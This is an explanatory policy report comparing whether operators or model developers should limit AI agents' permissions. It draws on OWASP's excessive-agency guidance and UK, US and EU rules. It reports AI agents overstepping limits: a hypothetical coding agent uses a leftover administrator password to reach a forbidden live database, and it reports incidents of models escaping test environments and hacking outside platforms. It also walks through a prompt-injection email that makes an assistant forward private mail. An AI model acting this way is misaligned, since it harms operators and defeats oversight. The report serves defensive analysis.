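# Who should answer for an AI agent's permissions: operators or model developers

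## The parties who decide what an AI agent can do

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to pursue a goal by taking actions in other computer systems, such as searching a database, sending an email or making a payment. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and handle office work. An agent can do harm only through the accounts, tools and data it can access, and several companies help decide what those are. One company trained the model, another may have built the agent around it, a third may have deployed it, and others run the services it acts on. Regulators and security specialists disagree about which of them should have to limit the agent's access.

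The law has no settled definition of an agent. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes broad agreement that an agent takes in information from its environment and acts on it, and adds that agents typically contain a general-purpose AI model. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for the coordinating software alone, and treats the model as an outside service that exchanges text with that software. The narrower usage makes it easier to see which part of the system acts.

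### How an agent acts

*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives the example of an assistant that summarises a person's email. The entry is part of a widely used list of security risks for software built on language models. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community of security practitioners, publishes the list.

A person asks an agent for a summary of the morning's mail. The agent's control software sends the model this request, along with a description of the available functions, such as one that lists messages and one that opens a message. The model returns text that names a function and the message to open. The software runs that function, fetches the email from the mail service, adds it to the text the model has already received, and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns a summary instead of another function call. The model only produces text,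 some of which other software turns into actions, so the model never accesses the mailbox itself.

The mail service determines whether the fetch succeeds. A permission is what a system will technically let the agent do, such as read a mailbox or delete a file. A credential is the password, key or token that proves to the service that the agent holds the permission. Google divides access to Gmail into "scopes", each a named level of access. The company that builds an app declares the scopes it wants, the person installing the app approves them on a consent screen, and the app receives a token that works only for those scopes. One scope covers labels and headers but not message bodies, another allows reading, others allow sending, and the widest lets an app permanently delete all of a person's mail, bypassing the trash.

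Google advises builders to pick the narrowest scope that will do the job. This follows the old security rule of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires. MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, lists breaches of that rule as a separate weakness and gives OWASP's term "excessive agency" as an alternative name. OWASP uses the term a little more broadly, for an agent with more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. Excessive agency is third in the ranking that OWASP (2026) announced in September.

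The email assistant in OWASP's example has this weakness, because it only needs to read email but the plug-in its builder chose can also send it. An attacker emails the user a message with instructions that make the model issue commands to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model reads. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs, a software-security vendor, that the problem comes from the architecture of language models. Instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, so defences can make a successful attack less likely but cannot rule it out.

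OWASP offers several ways to prevent the leak, and different parties control them. The builder could use a plug-in that can only read mail. The assistant could connect with a read-only token. Or the user could be required to review each draft and press "send".

### What each party decides

The model developer is the company that trains a general-purpose model and releases it or sells access to it. Its decisions affect how reliably the model picks the right function, how often it obeys an instruction buried in an email, and which requests it refuses. The developer does not choose which mailbox or functions another company later connects to the model.

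The agent builder connects a model to tools, instructions and control software. At this stage, an agent often gets more functions than it needs without anyone intending it. OWASP describes two ways this happens. A builder may need an agent only to read documents but choose a third-party plug-in that can also modify and delete them. Or a team may try one plug-in, switch to a better one, and leave the first connected. The builder also declares the scopes its app will request and decides whether any step in the loop waits for a human.

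The operator is the organisation or person that deploys the agent and grants its tools and credentials. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the operator the job of selecting models and tools, setting policies and provisioning credentials. An operator of the email assistant could connect it to one employee's mailbox or to an administrator's account that can open every mailbox. With the administrator's account, a single malicious email puts the whole firm's correspondence at risk.

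An operator that bought its agent has fewer choices than one that built it, since it may have to accept the declared scopes or not use the agent. It can still set some limits. For example, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, the pharmaceutical company MSD by default confines the agents inside its vendors' software to those vendors' own systems. Many organisations build the agents they operate, and a person who installs an assistant on a private account is both operator and user.

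Another party is the tool provider, the company whose outside service the agent acts on. In the example this is Google, which decides what scopes exist and so limits what everyone else can decide. A builder may want the assistant to draft replies but never send them, as in OWASP's last remedy, but every Gmail scope that allows an app to manage drafts also allows it to send. The builder therefore has to enforce that limit in its own software, where a mistake could undo it. Google also requires apps that ask to read a person's mail to pass additional verification, plus a security assessment if they store the data on servers or transmit it.

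The user approves an agent's access on the consent screen and then, if the builder has provided for it, approves its actions one at a time. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's cases, reads files without asking but asks before editing them. Approval to edit lapses at the end of the session, whereas approval to run a command can be permanent for a project. How well these approvals work depends on how carefully people review them. IMDA suggests that organisations track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, because a very low rate may mean that reviewers are approving actions without checking them. It also proposes that users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

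### Ability, tendency and permission

What a model can do, what it tends to do and what its permissions allow are different things that are easily confused. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points to a similar division in the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models. Under the code, model developers should examine a model's capabilities, its propensities (such as a tendency to hallucinate) and its affordances, which are roughly the opportunities its surroundings give it.

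Current models can write an email and call a function that sends it, so a lack of ability seldom protects the mailbox. Training can change a model's tendency to forward private mail when a stranger asks it to in a message. But if the assistant's permissions are limited to a read-only token, Gmail will reject the request to forward, whatever text the model produces.

An instruction such as "never send email" changes an agent's tendency to send email but not its permission to do so. IMDA therefore prefers access controls that block a function call over prompts that discourage it. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth similarly told ReversingLabs that permissions can be deterministic even though the model is probabilistic. FusionAuth sells software for managing logins and access, so Hayes has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but his reasoning is sound for any action the agent should never take.

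Permissions provide less control over actions the agent needs to take. An assistant that answers mail must have permission to send, and Gmail's send scope does not distinguish a polite reply from a leak. The outcome depends on the model's tendencies and on whoever reviews the drafts. Agents that operate a whole computer and browser raise the same problem on a larger scale, because they can click and type wherever a person could. IMDA treats autonomy, the agent's freedom to choose its own steps, as separate from the range of actions open to it. For example, an assistant with permission to send may still need approval for each message, while one that can only read may be free to plan its own work.

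Much of the disagreement over responsibility is about how much of the danger can be removed by limiting an agent's permissions, and how much still depends on the model's behaviour.

### One word, several companies

The documents that assign these responsibilities use different terms. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call the EU AI Act's terms unhelpful and use their own. They use "deployer" for the firms between the company that trains a model and the company that uses it, although the Act already uses that word for the user. "Provider" is ambiguous within the Act itself. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the Act has providers of models and providers of systems, and an agent usually involves both.

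| Word | Where it appears | Party it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | OWASP | Agent builder |
| Developer | Reed and colleagues | Model developer |
| Provider | EU AI Act | Model developer or agent builder, depending on whether the product is a model or a system |
| Deployer | EU AI Act, IMDA | Operator |
| Deployer | Reed and colleagues | Firm between developer and user, often the agent builder |
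| User | Reed and colleagues | Operator, such as a bank that runs an agent in its business |

A rule that "the deployer must limit the agent's access" would therefore bind the bank under the Act's meaning of "deployer", but under Reed and colleagues' meaning it would bind the software firm that adapted the model for the bank.

### Before the harm and after it

An advance duty requires someone to take precautions before anything goes wrong, while liability determines who pays afterward. For the email assistant, an advance duty might require the builder to remove the send function before the first customer signs up, and a regulator could enforce it even if no mail had ever leaked. A liability claim would require a leak and a person who had lost something because of it.

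*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points to two kinds of rule that already exist in the EU. The AI Act assigns obligations to participants along the supply chain. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, companies that make software or components are strictly liable for defects in them, which means that an injured person need not prove carelessness. In the United States, California's lawsuit against OpenAI is testing how well existing laws, written with humans in mind, deal with breaches by AI models and agents after the fact.

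Who should have to limit an agent's permissions in advance is a separate question from who should pay after harm, and the answer need not be the same company. A legislature could require agent builders to remove unneeded functions and still allow the victim of a leak to sue the operator, leaving the operator to recover its losses from the builder under their contract.

Existing guidance and rules address different parties. Google's *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* tells builders of Android apps to apply least privilege to every tool that a model can trigger. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's code of practice is for developers of the most advanced models and does not cover AI systems. However, its signatories accept that they should consider the software that others may foreseeably integrate their models into.

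Responsibility could fall on the operator, and on the agent builder if that is a separate company, because they choose the agent's functions and give it credentials. It could instead fall on the model developer, because the same model is used in many agents and brings its tendencies to all of them. A third option is to divide responsibility, following the principle in *Delegation Rights* (2026) that it should fall on whichever party is best placed to prevent, monitor or control the particular risk.

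## The case for holding the operator responsible

Nobody can say whether an agent has too much access without knowing what the agent is for. Permission to change customer records is unnecessary for an assistant that answers questions about opening hours, and essential for one that corrects addresses. The case for holding the operator responsible starts from this point:

1. The operator decides what the agent is for.
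2. Only that purpose shows which functions and permissions are excessive.
3. The operator can withdraw access at once, for example by revoking a credential.
4. The operator should therefore have the duty to keep the agent's access within its purpose.

A model developer rarely knows what a particular agent will be used for. It sells one model to many customers, and some want an agent that sends email while others want one that never does, so no single limit on sending would suit them all. Retraining the model would also take far longer than revoking an agent's access token. In *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, Hennis (2026) lists what the deploying organisation decides: the agent's tasks, the systems and credentials it can reach, who approved that access and who monitors the agent. Hennis writes that all of this is in the organisation's configuration and procedures, and none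 of it is in the developer's code.

The agent's builder often knows its purpose too. A company that sells an email summariser decides what the product is for before any customer buys it, so it can leave out the function for sending email. When the builder and the operator are separate companies, the argument therefore applies to both.

The case for holding the operator responsible is weaker when an agent has an open-ended purpose. Someone who installs an assistant to help with whatever comes up has not ruled anything out, and a coding agent may need to run almost any command. The operator can still grant access one task at a time. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that an agent's credential should reach only what the agent strictly needs, expire quickly and be easy to revoke. But someone then has to think about access for every new task, which is much of the work that people buy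 such agents to avoid.

### Three causes of excessive agency

OWASP's 2025 entry traces excessive agency to three root causes: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. An agent can have any of them without the others, so the operator's duty would include a separate remedy for each.

Excessive functionality may be a whole plug-in or part of an open-ended one. OWASP gives the example of an agent that has to write output to a file. If the builder gives the agent a function that runs any command on the computer, it can write the file, but it can also do everything else the command line allows. A function that only writes files does the same job with far less risk. For the email assistant, the remedy is a plug-in that can only read messages. If a malicious message then leads the model to request a "send" function, the control software has none to run.

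This blocks only one way of getting emails out of the mailbox. If the assistant can also fetch web pages, an attacker could have it request a page on the attacker's site with the text of a private email in the URL. OWASP advises builders to leave out page fetching wherever the application does not need it.

An extension has excessive permissions when its credential allows more than its job requires. OWASP describes an extension that only needs to read data but logs in to the database with an identity that can also change, add and delete records. For the email assistant, the remedy is a read-only token. This is more reliable than a plug-in without a send function, because the mail service will reject any attempt to send mail with that token, even if a builder later adds a second plug-in or the original one has a bug.

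An agent has excessive autonomy when it carries out high-impact actions, such as deleting a user's documents, without anyone confirming them. In the email example, the remedy is for the user to read each draft and press "send". An assistant that has to write mail needs this remedy because a read-only plug-in or token would prevent it from doing so.

OWASP distinguishes these remedies from measures that only limit damage. An hourly cap on the assistant's outgoing messages would not stop the first leaked email, but it would give the operator a chance to notice before the assistant sent hundreds more.

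OWASP also tells builders to put authorisation in the downstream system, meaning the database, mail service or other software that the agent acts on, rather than rely on the model to decide what is allowed. It cites the principle of complete mediation, under which the system checks every request against its security policy. If the model judged each action instead, it would do so with the attacker's message in its input, and the attacker could word that message to win approval as well. The operator runs the downstream system and sets the policy when the agent acts on the company's own database, but Google runs it when the agent acts on Gmail.

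### A duty that does not depend on the model

OWASP defines excessive agency as the weakness that lets damaging actions happen "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The model may be poor, or a harmless but badly written prompt may have led it to make something up. A malicious user, a compromised plug-in or another compromised agent in the same system may have manipulated it. If the agent's token is read-only, the mail service rejects its attempts to send email in all of these cases.

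This makes the operator a convenient regulated party, meaning the person or company that bears a legal duty. An inspector could compare an agent's permissions with its task without having to test the model or find out why it failed. An operator also could not excuse a breach by blaming the model, since the duty is based on the assumption that models will sometimes fail.

The history of prompt injection supports that assumption. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, told ReversingLabs that three years ago prompt injection seemed comparable to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form, and which careful programming can largely prevent. He said the hope that prompt injection could be prevented in the same way has proved false, because attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. The project's leaders now recommend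 that teams stop trying to build a model immune to manipulation and instead design the surrounding system so that nothing critical breaks when an attacker fools the model.

Google similarly tells Android developers that the core problem is the broad and poorly controlled scope of a model's actions. Google also trains models, so it has an interest in advice that leaves the work to its customers. OWASP does not sell models, though some of its project's sponsors sell security products for agents.

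Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that limiting an AI system's agency does more harm than the problem it is meant to solve, because the system becomes less able to find and repair its own security gaps. Maccherone also argued that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, since the agent generates it afresh on every run, and would rather focus on detecting failures quickly than add more approval steps. That is a good argument against rules that try to list every acceptable action, but a weak one against a read-only token, which works without any prediction of what the agent will do. Maccherone is right that limits can hinder self-repair, since an agent that has to fix software needs permission to change it.

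### The 2026 edition

Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the edition of the list that OWASP (2026) published in August. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that the rise reflects what organisations now run. When the project first drew up the list, most applications were chat windows or single-step tools. By 2026, agents with memory, file access and multi-step tasks had become normal.

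OWASP also changed how it ranks the risks. Earlier editions relied only on practitioners' judgement. For this one, according to ReversingLabs, the project gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and its classifiers found 6,639 of them detailed enough to sort. The practitioners' vote now counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one quarter. The project's leaders said a quarter is enough to move an entry by a tier when practitioners' perceptions differ widely from the evidence, but not enough for one noisy year of data to override the vote.

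Third place therefore mainly reflects what practitioners worry about, which can differ considerably from the recorded incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection, the top entry, would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the project's leaders as saying they learned more from where practitioners' concerns and the incident data disagreed than from where they agreed.

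Excessive agency may have firmer support. In a comment OWASP published with its September announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity called it the risk on which expert judgement and the record agree most clearly. But Zenity sells security for AI agents, and Infosecurity Magazine reports a close match between vote and data for a different risk, the disclosure of sensitive information.

Even a perfect match would show only that broad access often does damage, not who could have limited it. According to the website Claw Times, attackers used Anthropic's Claude and related tools around the turn of 2026 to prepare attacks on Mexican government agencies, and exposed about 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data. OWASP filed the case under excessive agency and under tool misuse, an entry in its separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The attackers were running the AI tools themselves, so a duty on operators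 to limit access would not have restrained them.

Few of the list's intended readers can retrain the model their company uses. The 2025 entry mostly addresses developers who build applications. OWASP describes the 2026 edition as a guide for developers, architects, security teams and chief information security officers, a group that includes the staff who protect an agent once it is running. Advice for these readers would focus on permissions no matter who should be legally responsible. The list is therefore better evidence that limiting access works than that operators alone should have to set the limits.

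### Regulators and the organisation that uses the agent

Some regulators have reached a similar position by applying laws that predate AI agents. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority states in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a business is responsible for what its AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The business may break the law if it does not check that the supplier took appropriate steps to train the agent, and fines for breaking consumer law can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

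The comparison with an employee fits the argument from purpose, because an employer decides which keys to give a new employee based on the job, and can take them back the same day. But the CMA's guidance is about how businesses treat consumers, and it contains no rule on permissions. The corrections it suggests, such as refining prompts and workflows, mostly change an agent's behaviour. The threat of a large fine also gives a business a reason to limit the agent's access, though the CMA does not say so.

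The CMA also belongs to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), with the UK regulators for finance, data protection and communications. In March 2026 the forum published *The Future of Agentic AI*, a paper on how UK regulation applies to agents. According to the law firm Ashurst, the paper is clear that an agent's autonomy does not reduce legal accountability. Ashurst also describes what it calls the "many hands" problem, in which businesses and consumers struggle to tell who is responsible when a model provider, a system provider and a deployer are all involved and errors cascade.

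The four regulators followed this on 30 October with a joint statement, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), which covers how existing law applies to personal AI agents. In November 2026 the DRCF's members also wrote to ministers about what they expect of firms that bring such agents to market. If an agent's autonomy does not reduce a company's accountability, the company cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent acted alone. That principle would apply equally to model developers and operators, so it does not settle which of them should answer for an agent's permissions.

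Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), discussed agents at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September. Ferguson said that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody would ask what to do about the tool. He objected to the idea that agents break loose with wills of their own. He said audit trails show that in many cases where companies claimed this had happened, the agents had followed instructions. Zweifel-Keegan infers that companies will need logs of who authorised each task, what permissions they granted and what limits they enforced.

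These were conference remarks, not a rule, and they only partly support the case for holding the operator responsible. Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*, reports that Ferguson was answering a question about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government health portal. Ferguson replied that the man who wielded the hammer should suffer the consequences. The agent was OpenAI's own, so in this case a model developer wielded the hammer. Hennis notes that Reuters, too, took the remarks to be about developers who instruct agents. Within days, reports confirmed that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR, partly over their safety controls for agents.

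Ferguson came closer to the case for holding operators responsible in an earlier dispute. In 2024 the FTC penalised Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool that could generate fake customer reviews. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, dissented, arguing that penalising a developer merely because other people could use a general-purpose tool to deceive stretched the agency's authority and might discourage innovation. The FTC withdrew its order against Rytr at the end of 2025, when Ferguson was chairman.

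However, a rule that assigns responsibility to whoever gave the instruction has a gap. In OWASP's example, the mailbox owner asked for a summary, and an attacker's message caused the leak. Nobody with authority over the assistant told it to forward anything, so responsibility would fall on the attacker, whom the victim may never find. The argument from purpose works better here, because the builder or operator had left the assistant with a send function that it didn't need for summarising.

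### Responsibility for what a party accepts

In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (August 2026), Mark Burgess uses a different argument to place responsibility on the operator. Burgess works from Promise Theory, a way of analysing systems whose parts act independently. Its basic rule is that each part can make promises only about its own behaviour. Burgess derives from this a "Downstream Principle", under which the choice to accept an offer belongs to the party that accepts it, as when one person throws a ball and another decides whether to catch it.

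An agent's software can reject any action the model proposes. Burgess therefore holds the company that integrated the agent responsible for acting on the model's reply, and the agent's owner ultimately responsible for the agent. Users who have agreed to a tool's terms also use it at their own risk, so the tool's provider is responsible only for serious bugs.

The principle also applies to parties other than the operator. The model's provider accepted the prompt and could have refused it, whoever configured the tool let the request through, and the end user chose to use the service. Burgess gives the user the final responsibility for that choice. This is hard to accept when the user is a member of the public who installs an email assistant, and Burgess concedes that people often agree to terms and conditions "with only half a thought".

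The power to refuse something is a good reason to impose a duty only if the party accepting it can tell what it is getting. Buyers often cannot, which is one reason product liability law exists. The manufacturer of a car with faulty brakes has to pay even though the buyer could have turned the car down. Burgess also concedes that negligence in making an offer, as well as in accepting one, can shift the balance of blame.

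### Operators who cannot judge a model

Many operators know little more about their agents than that member of the public. A bank can employ people to test a model before connecting it to anything, but a shop with four employees that buys an agent and leaves the default settings alone has no way to judge the model inside. A duty on operators would therefore fall on many businesses that seem least able to meet it. The CMA's comparison with an employee does not help them much, because an employer can interview a candidate and ask for references.

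The best answer to this objection is that an operator can apply least privilege without knowing anything about the model. OWASP describes an agent that uses a product database to recommend purchases to customers. It needs to read the products table, but it does not need access to other tables or permission to add, change or delete records. The operator can work this out from the agent's job alone, and the limit remains correct if the supplier switches to a worse model. Hayes told ReversingLabs that with access this narrow, what would have been a breach becomes only an entry in a log.

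This assumes that the shopkeeper can find the setting and change it. If a product comes with full access and no narrower option, the shop can only accept that access or go without the product. The duty would then do more good if it fell on the agent builder, which can ship the product with the narrowest access that works and require customers to opt in to anything more. Much of what OWASP recommends for preventing excessive functionality is already the builder's work. The builder can also limit access without studying the model, because it knows what the product is for.

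The answer is less convincing for autonomy. Hennis gives the example of a sales team that lets an agent change its customer database and asks it to merge duplicate records. The agent merges the records of two different customers, and the firm loses one customer's history. Merging requires permission to change the database, so the permission is not excessive. The team's mistake is to have nobody review the merges. Whether review is worth the staff time depends on how often the agent gets a merge wrong, which depends partly on the model. A firm that followed OWASP's advice to have a person approve every high-impact action would not have to make this judgment, but a small firm may not be able to afford the staff time.

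The team could estimate the error rate by running the agent on a copy of its records, in line with the CMA's advice to test agents before deploying them. This trial would catch common mistakes but probably miss rare ones, and it would reveal little about how the agent handles text that an attacker has written to deceive it. The estimate may also become inaccurate as soon as the model developer releases an update.

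## The case for holding the model developer responsible

A model update can make every agent that uses the model more or less likely to obey instructions in an attacker's email, even if no operator changes a setting. No one but the model developer can affect so many agents at once. People who would hold the developer responsible can accept that operators grant the credentials, but they argue that the limits operators set will always leave some danger, and that the developer's training and release decisions largely determine how much.

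### A few developers and very many agents

Few companies train the most capable models. The EU's code of practice has a safety and security chapter that its drafters expected to concern between 5 and 15 companies, according to their statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. A regulator could inspect that many companies every year, but not every business that connects an agent to a mailbox.

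Suppose that 100,000 firms run email assistants that use the same model and have permission to send email. A regulator could try to persuade half of them to switch to read-only access, or the developer could halve the rate at which the model obeys malicious emails. If attackers sent each firm one such email, the two measures would prevent about the same number of leaks, but the first would require 50,000 firms to act rather than one.

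But attackers can send more than one email, which weakens this argument. If a model obeys 2% of malicious messages and each attempt is independent, 100 messages give an attacker an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Halving the rate to 1% only lowers that chance to 63%. An assistant with a read-only token cannot send mail, no matter how many messages it receives. A better model gives every firm slightly more protection, but much less than a firm would get by narrowing the assistant's permissions.

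When many firms rely on the same model, an update that makes it more likely to follow planted instructions makes them all easier to attack on the same day, often without their knowing. That is a good reason to require testing before release, when the developer can still hold the update back for everyone.

### Expertise and money

A shop with four employees cannot test the model that its agent runs on, but the company that trained the model can. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes tests that only a model developer could arrange. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree, in most cases, to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released model and to the version of it with the fewest safety measures. Comparing the two shows how much of the model's good behaviour depends on measures that an attacker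 might defeat. A customer normally gets only the finished product and so cannot make this comparison.

A developer that runs its model on its own computers may also see the same attack against many customers, while each customer sees only one odd email. The developer has the staff to investigate and the money to retrain the model.

However, this expertise is mostly about models, and the developer cannot use it to work out which tables in a shop's database an agent needs to read. The argument therefore better supports a duty to test models and warn customers than a duty to set each customer's permissions.

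### Whether a model respects a limit

Suppose an operator gives a coding agent access to a test copy of a database but no credential for the live one. The agent cannot get its change to work on the copy. It finds the administrator's password for the live database in an old file that it can read, and it logs in. Since the live database accepts the password, the agent technically had permission all along, and the operator had failed to notice.

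The operator should have deleted the file, but large organisations have many such files, and a more capable agent will find more of them. Precautions that were adequate may become inadequate with a newer model, and the developer decides how capable the next model will be.

Training also affects what the agent does once it has found the password. If the developer rewarded the model only for finishing tasks, the model may try another way in when one system denies it access. If the developer also penalised it for getting round restrictions, it is more likely to stop and report the problem. An operator can instruct the agent to do the same, but cannot retrain a model that ignores the instruction.

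There is some evidence that models get round restrictions. The Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The release supports tighter regulation, and it does not separate incidents that better training would have prevented from those that better isolation would have.

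### Harm before there is a customer

A developer uses a new model for some time before selling it. Staff may have it write code, run experiments or attack practice targets, and each use requires tools and credentials. If an agent escapes at this stage, there is no outside operator to hold responsible. OpenAI's agents escaped this way in July 2026, when they broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test.

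When a developer uses its own agents internally, a rule that takes effect once a product goes on the market would come too late, as would advice written for businesses that buy agents. The developer is also the operator in this case, so a duty on operators could cover it if the legislature worded the duty broadly enough. But the models used inside the company are often more capable than those on sale, and they may have fewer safety measures. Internal use is the strongest of the four arguments for a rule that names developers, because no one else can take precautions.

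### Three sets of rules for model developers

Legislators have accepted much of this reasoning. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most advanced models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The EU has a code of practice. Because these rules address models that escape human control, one might reasonably assume they also govern what an agent can access.

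California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 (State of California, *California SB 53*, 2025). New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature rewrote in 2026 through *S. 8828* (New York State Senate). The table compares both laws with the safety and security chapter of the EU code.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | EU code, safety chapter |
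|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary way of complying with the AI Act |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ computing operations in training | Same as SB 53 | General-purpose models "with systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates | Same as SB 53 | Companies that sign, with simpler terms for small ones |
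| Autonomy risk | Serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight; a model evading its developer's or user's control | Same as SB 53 | People losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Tool access as a source of risk | No mention | No mention | Signatories must consider it |
| Human oversight as a source of risk | Only where a model used internally circumvents it | Same as SB 53 | Signatories must consider it |
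| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None in the code; for breaches of the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### California

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic only if the developer's model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight" or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

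An assistant that leaks one firm's correspondence is far below this threshold. Suppose instead that an electricity company gave an agent administrator access to the software that runs its network. The developer might have to consider the possibility of a resulting disaster in its framework, and it would have to report one that met the Act's definition. But the Act would not stop the company from granting the access or require the developer to prevent it.

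The Act requires developers to report "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" but never defines loss of control. It also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not contribute materially. After an accident with an agent that had far too much access, a developer would probably argue that the permissions caused the harm and the model contributed little.

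When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish the model's intended uses and any general restrictions it chooses to place on use. It must report a critical incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. These summaries cover the period before a model has customers, and the framework must address the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight.

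The Act could enforce a limit on permissions indirectly, by penalizing a large developer that breaks its own framework. If a company's framework stated that its internal agents would have no internet access without a manager's approval, California's attorney general could sue if an engineer connected one without that approval. But the company writes the framework, and can remove the promise as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it.

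### New York

New York's legislature copied most of these definitions and duties. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), the section of state business law that sets out the framework, is marked as effective from 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 no developer has to comply yet. From that date, developers will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California. They will also have to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can demand further reports.

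The original RAISE Act would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A regulator might have used that to argue that a model was unsafe to release for use with certain tools. The 2026 version has no such prohibition. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

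The amended RAISE Act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or critical incident. Developers would often point to the operator that granted the access. The clause does not guarantee that this defence will succeed, but it shows that the legislature did not intend the Act to place all responsibility on developers.

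### The EU code

The EU code comes closer to addressing permissions. According to CSET, signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. An appendix lists a model's access to tools and the level of human oversight as possible sources of risk. It also lists the abilities to work autonomously and to use tools, including a whole computer, as capabilities that may make a model dangerous.

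A signatory therefore cannot assess its model as if the model only produced text. Samwald and colleagues require the signatory's pre-release report to the EU's AI Office to explain its assumptions about how customers will build the model into AI systems. If the signatory runs its own agents on the model, it must monitor the model inside them.

Unlike either US law, the code also requires a signatory to decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria that it sets and justifies itself, and to proceed only if they are. If they are not, it must first reduce them, and it may have to withhold the model or limit its sale through licences and usage restrictions. Under this rule, a developer could decide that its model was acceptable only if customers kept it away from industrial control systems. But the developer chooses whether to impose that condition, and a customer who broke the licence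 would still have a working credential.

The code's examples of safety measures include training a model to refuse some requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and initially offering it only to vetted users. The last measure restricts who can use the model but doesn't limit its permissions once a vetted customer connects it to a payment system.

The code's closest equivalent to an access limit is one of its security measures. To stop a model from copying its own parameters out of the company, the code suggests sandboxes such as virtual machines, which isolate the model from other systems. Signatories may use a different measure that achieves the same objective. Sandboxing restricts what a model can reach inside the developer's company, but it is meant to protect the model from theft and doesn't limit an agent's access to a customer's mailbox.

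The code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof that a company has complied with the AI Act. The Act's penalties apply whether or not a company follows the code. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's powers to demand information, access models and recall them begin on 2 August 2026. A recall would be a much heavier sanction than a $1 million fine, but it would remove the model from every agent, including those with well-chosen permissions.

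These rules therefore do not govern the permissions of customers' agents. All three require developers to assess and reduce severe risks and to disclose what they have done, and the EU code makes tool access part of the assessment. None of them requires anyone to limit an agent's access to what its task needs.

Legislators could easily have written such a rule. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) contains one. Under the code, both developers and system operators should grant an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and should assess the risks of granting them. The rule has no threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion.

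### Proposals that go further

California may soon require more of developers. In November 2026 the Governor released recommendations under which the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI without human input. The announcement includes no limit on the tools or data an agent can reach, though a shutdown order would end an agent's access along with everything else the model was doing.

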